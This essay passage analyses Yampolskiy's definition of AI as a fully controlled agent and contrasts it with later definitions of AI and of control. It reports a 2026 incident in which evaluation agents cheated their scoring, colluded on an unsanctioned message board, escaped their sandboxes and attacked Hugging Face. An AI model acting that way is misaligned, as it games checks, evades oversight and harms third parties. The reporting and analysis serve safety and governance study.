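They may not disagree with the literal thesis, either. Russell wants machines that learn what people prefer and always remain somewhat unsure about it. Yampolskiy objects that a machine that doesn't know how it should do its job isn't safely controlled. Russell could grant that this falls short of full control and still think it good enough. He and Yampolskiy disagree about whether anything less than full control is worth much.

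In the 2021 interview, Yampolskiy argued that a system making a billion decisions a minute will fail on its first day even if it is extremely reliable, and that one failure might destroy all of humanity. The arithmetic supports the first claim. At one failure per trillion decisions, such a system would fail about 1.4 times a day on average and, if the failures were independent, would have only about a 24% chance of getting through a day without one. The assumption that any one of these failures could be fatal is doubtful, because people notice and correct most failures of control.

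In the same interview he named two requirements that might make "a pretty good solution": people can undo any change, and humanity is in no danger of catastrophe. These are much weaker than the requirements he lists for full control. The 2022 paper also describes an equilibrium at which people give up some capability for some control and get a very beneficial system with limited risk. So Yampolskiy sometimes treats partial control as valuable, although he insists on full control elsewhere.

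More recent work also treats full control and useful control as separate questions. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) proved from undecidability that nobody can fully control agentic systems, and then looked for "soft controllability". They ran ten ethical debates among language models and analysed 1,029 comments. Contrarian AI agents often shifted the opinions of openly available models, while a human provocateur rarely shifted those of commercial ones. They treat influence as a matter of degree, but their comparison can't show which models are easier to influence, because the provocateurs differed.

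The word "full" causes another difficulty. Yampolskiy cites as evidence the engineers' maxim that anything that can fail will fail. If that counts against full control, it also counts against the tic-tac-toe program, since the computer running it can overheat. The uncontrollability thesis is then true, but only because nobody fully controls any machine, and the control definition applies to nothing. If the standard is loose enough to admit tic-tac-toe on an ordinary computer, Yampolskiy has to show that every possible superintelligence would fail to meet it. His arguments about speed and the intelligence gap make this plausible for many designs, but none proves it for all.

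### Neural networks and the word "AI"

Near the end of the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy writes that if a system is "not algorithmic, like a neural network, by definition you do not control it". Under the control definition, this excludes most of what people now call AI, including chatbots and image recognisers, because they run on neural networks. It wouldn't exclude programs that people write by hand, but most of those don't adapt, so they fail Wang's condition for intelligence. Almost the only system that might qualify is Wang's own NARS, which learns and isn't a neural network, provided somebody fully controls it.

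The sentence is hard to defend as it stands, because a neural network does run an algorithm, as the feed-forward example shows. Yampolskiy presumably means that nobody wrote the rules behind its answers, since training set the millions or billions of numbers that produce them. In the interview he described a network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant, who is then told that the reason was bad credit. That explanation leaves out nearly everything that went into the decision. This is good evidence that people don't fully understand such systems, and a reason to doubt that they can set every relevant property. But somebody could overturn this evidence by learning to read and edit the numbers, so a definition can't settle the matter in advance. The same paper gives Siri as an example of explicit control, although Siri uses neural networks to recognise speech.

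His titles and popular articles also use "AI" in the ordinary sense. In a magazine article, *The uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy wrote that AI and its superintelligent successor "could never be fully controlled". In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, another popular version of his argument, he concludes that no form of human control over AI is achievable. Under the 2020 definition, both statements contradict themselves, as does the title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. The definition also settles the question in the title of the 2022 paper, since anything under full control must be controllable.

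Von Wendt and Ellen replaced "AI" with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) wherever the paper meant general or superintelligent systems. This makes the subject clearer but doesn't remove the contradiction, because "AGI" still contains the word "artificial". To state his thesis in his own terms, Yampolskiy would have to either drop that word and write about uncontrollable intelligence, or say that nobody will ever build an artificial superintelligence. Most readers would take the second statement as a prediction that the dangerous machines will never exist.

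## Later definitions of AI and of control, and the systems of 2026

Direct discussion of Yampolskiy's definition is hard to find in the literature of 2025 and 2026, but other writers have defined "AI" and "control" differently.

### Definitions of AI that leave out the controller

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, proposed defining AI "in the obvious way", as an entity that is both artificial and intelligent. This definition has the same form as the control definition but keeps roughly the everyday meaning of "artificial".

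Schwitzgebel reached this position by ruling out the alternatives. "Intelligent machines" is too broad, because in one standard sense the human body is a machine. "Intelligent computers" either includes people, who can also follow the steps of a computation, or restricts AI to digital programmable devices and excludes analogue ones. A definition based on designing and building seems to exclude programs that arise through reproduction and selection. He therefore relies on familiar examples, from the early chatbot ELIZA and the chess computer Deep Blue to ChatGPT and delivery robots. ELIZA would not meet Wang's condition for intelligence, because it never adapted to anything.

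For Schwitzgebel, a machine that nobody controls is still an AI, because losing its controller doesn't change how it came into being. He doesn't say exactly what makes a thing artificial, and he expects future systems to look less programmed and more evolved, selected and trained, until it becomes unclear whether the word "artificial" applies. This brings him fairly close to Yampolskiy, since the less people determined about a system, the less clearly it counts as artificial. But Schwitzgebel is concerned with how the system originated, rather than whether anyone controls it now.

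The European Union's AI Act of 2024 had to define AI more exactly, because it imposes legal duties on companies. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so adaptation, Wang's central condition, is optional. The Act's preamble explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A system therefore needs a little independence to qualify, but there is no upper limit, so a machine that ignored everyone would still be an AI system. A system that escaped its makers' control would also still qualify, because the definition depends on how the system was designed to operate.

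The preamble also excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe program, his one clear example of full control, is therefore probably not an AI system under EU law.

Safety researchers also need a name for uncontrolled machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. If AI must be fully controlled by definition, no AI system could ever fit that description.

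### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. An honest lottery winner doesn't control the result either, because no honest player can win reliably.

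Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets the routes and lets its drivers decide how to drive them. By Yampolskiy's list, the company has as little control over a driver as any employer has over an employee. For Chin and colleagues, the company is in control as long as it can reliably get parcels delivered on time and at reasonable cost. That requires the drivers' goals to fit the company's well enough, though not perfectly.

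Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. When Air Canada's chatbot offered discounts against company policy, the airline lost control of what the chatbot offered customers, but not of its flight operations. Yampolskiy's definition of AI as a fully controlled agent doesn't account for such differences.

More fundamentally, Yampolskiy defines control by what people can do to a machine, whereas Chin and colleagues define it by whether people can get what they want, with or without power over the machine. Either kind of control can exist without the other. One of Chin and colleagues' examples of lost control is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Every program involved might obey its user perfectly, and so could be under full control by Yampolskiy's standard, yet the court can no longer do its job. Conversely,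 they think humanity might keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling every AI system.

This account is more useful for most purposes, but it might let people seem to stay in control simply by wanting less, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. They partly address this by counting it as a failure of control when people give up productive goals for unproductive ones, but somebody still has to judge which goals are productive.

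They cite a 2020 work by Yampolskiy among the sources that treat loss of control as people losing control over AI systems. They object that such sources consider only the machine, and this objection also applies to Yampolskiy's definition of AI as a fully controlled agent.

### Yampolskiy's wording in 2026

In an interview recorded on 1 September for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy told the host, Nate Hagens, that people use the term AI "to mean very different technologies". The important distinction for him is now between narrow, helpful tools, which he is happy with, and general superintelligent agents, which he opposes. Both count as AI in this usage, including the agents he says nobody could control.

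The narrow tools are roughly the ones he thinks people can check. A tester can list the ways a flight-booking program might go wrong, such as booking a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, but nobody can write a similar list for a system that invents new physics.

His standard for controlling superintelligence is as strict as ever. He compares the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", which would never make a mistake, however capable it became and whoever attacked it. The analogy with perpetual motion makes his case look stronger than it is, because perpetual motion contradicts well-tested laws of physics and nobody has found a comparable law about control. His point about timing is better. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but he thinks a sufficiently capable system is already dangerous during the test.

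### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents OpenAI was running broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

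METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a repost of METR's findings, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Three people conducted the investigation at OpenAI over a total of six days, focusing mostly on the week of 7 to 13 July. Yampolskiy described the episode as four months of thousands of agents working together. His description is well above METR's figures for that week, though METR also mentions earlier incidents during training.

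To count as AI by the control definition, these agents must first be intelligent. Wang doubted that a network is intelligent if its makers train it and then freeze it. But these agents changed their methods over several days, with limited time and incomplete knowledge, so we can grant that they were intelligent. Whether they were AI then depends on how strictly one interprets "full control".

Under a literal reading of Yampolskiy's definition, OpenAI's agents were never AI. Full control would have required OpenAI to be able to choose the agents' final goals and remove individual abilities at will, and there is no sign that it could. On this reading, the break-in showed that OpenAI had never fully controlled them.

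A regulator might set a lower threshold for a test environment, such as requiring agents to stay in their sandboxes and stop when told to. If the agents met that threshold at the start, they were AI then. They stopped being AI when they got around their isolation, before they reached Hugging Face, and became AI again once OpenAI had contained them. This resembles the story of the engineer's lost keys, but with 1,200 agents. The threshold also gives strange results for individual agents. About 500 of those on the message board didn't join the attack, and METR's investigation describes one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. That agent behaved well, but it was outside its sandbox's isolation like the others, so it would also stop being AI.

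If "controllable" replaces "controlled", the agents may have been AI throughout, provided that OpenAI could have stopped them at any point. This is the most charitable version of the definition, but it leaves out what went wrong. An operator who doesn't know there is anything to stop won't use an off switch. After the incident, Yampolskiy himself worried about what else agents might have done that nobody has noticed. Chin and colleagues account for this problem by describing control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which a failure of sensing is enough to break the loop.

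### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, requires much less than full control. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Claude may still disagree and may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it isn't supposed to use deception or sabotage to get its way.

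Anthropic says it asks its models to tolerate correction because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason only makes sense if Anthropic lacks full control, since a company that could set every value in a model, and check that it had done so, would not need to ask the model to tolerate correction in case its values were wrong.

So Claude isn't an AI under the literal definition, and it wasn't one before January either, since publishing a document doesn't give anyone new power over the model's goals. Under a lower threshold, Claude is an AI as long as Anthropic can actually correct it, retrain it or shut it down. OpenAI's trouble in July doesn't change this, but it is a reason to check whether Anthropic has that control.

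A thief's full control of a stolen model would satisfy the control definition, but Anthropic's use of the word "appropriate" also restricts who the overseer can be.

### A law that used the control definition

If a statute made developers liable for harm done by "an artificial intelligence" and used Yampolskiy's definition, OpenAI's lawyers could argue in a suit over the July break-in that the statute didn't apply. The agents weren't under full control when they entered Hugging Face, the lawyers could say, so no artificial intelligence had done any harm. The plaintiff's best evidence that control had failed would support this defense.

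With a lower threshold, the agents would still be AI while they were in their sandboxes, so a rule that developers must test their safeguards before an evaluation would still apply. But the duties to report an escape, recover the system and pay for the damage would lapse just when they were needed. The literal reading is worse because the agents would never have been AI, so the statute would never have covered them and a careless developer would have fewer legal duties than a careful one.

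A drafter could try to fix this by covering any system that is or ever was under full control. That would help with the lower threshold but not with the literal reading, since a system that was never fully controlled would still be exempt. It would be simpler to define AI by what it is and where it came from, so that the definition still applies after control is lost, just as the keeper of a tiger remains responsible for it after it escapes.

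Yampolskiy's defenders can reasonably reply that full control should be a standard developers must meet, rather than a test for which systems the law covers. An uncontrolled system would then violate the standard but still be covered by the law. The EU's AI Act already separates the standard from the definition. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* makes a similar separation. It describes three levels of autonomy: pursuing set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives. Its title rules out systems at the third level that lack responsible human oversight, but the paper still counts them as AI.

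If the uncontrollability thesis is true, requiring literal full control of a superintelligence amounts to banning it. Yampolskiy would welcome that, since in the September interview he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and said a pause wasn't enough. But the same requirement would also rule out most of the narrow tools he wants to keep, because they run on neural networks and he has written that nobody controls those.

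A workable standard would have to require less than full control, and some evidence suggests that partial control can be worth having. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends limiting what agents are permitted to do and how much damage they can cause. Luuk uses "control" for the set of actions an agent can carry out, rather than for human control over the agent, so in this sense the July agents gained control when they broke out.

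Luuk tested the idea in a simulation in which an agent makes progress by trying hypotheses. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success at each step is therefore β + (1 − β)r. An agent with a β of 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, however rare the good hypotheses are. In a purely digital setting it was 8.6 times as fast. When Luuk required slow authorisation for ten of the problem's hundred dimensions, the advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents had to wait.

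The simulated agents accept the delay, whereas the agents in July got around the barriers OpenAI had set up. A regulator who relied on checkpoints would need to know that they work on the systems they are meant to slow down.
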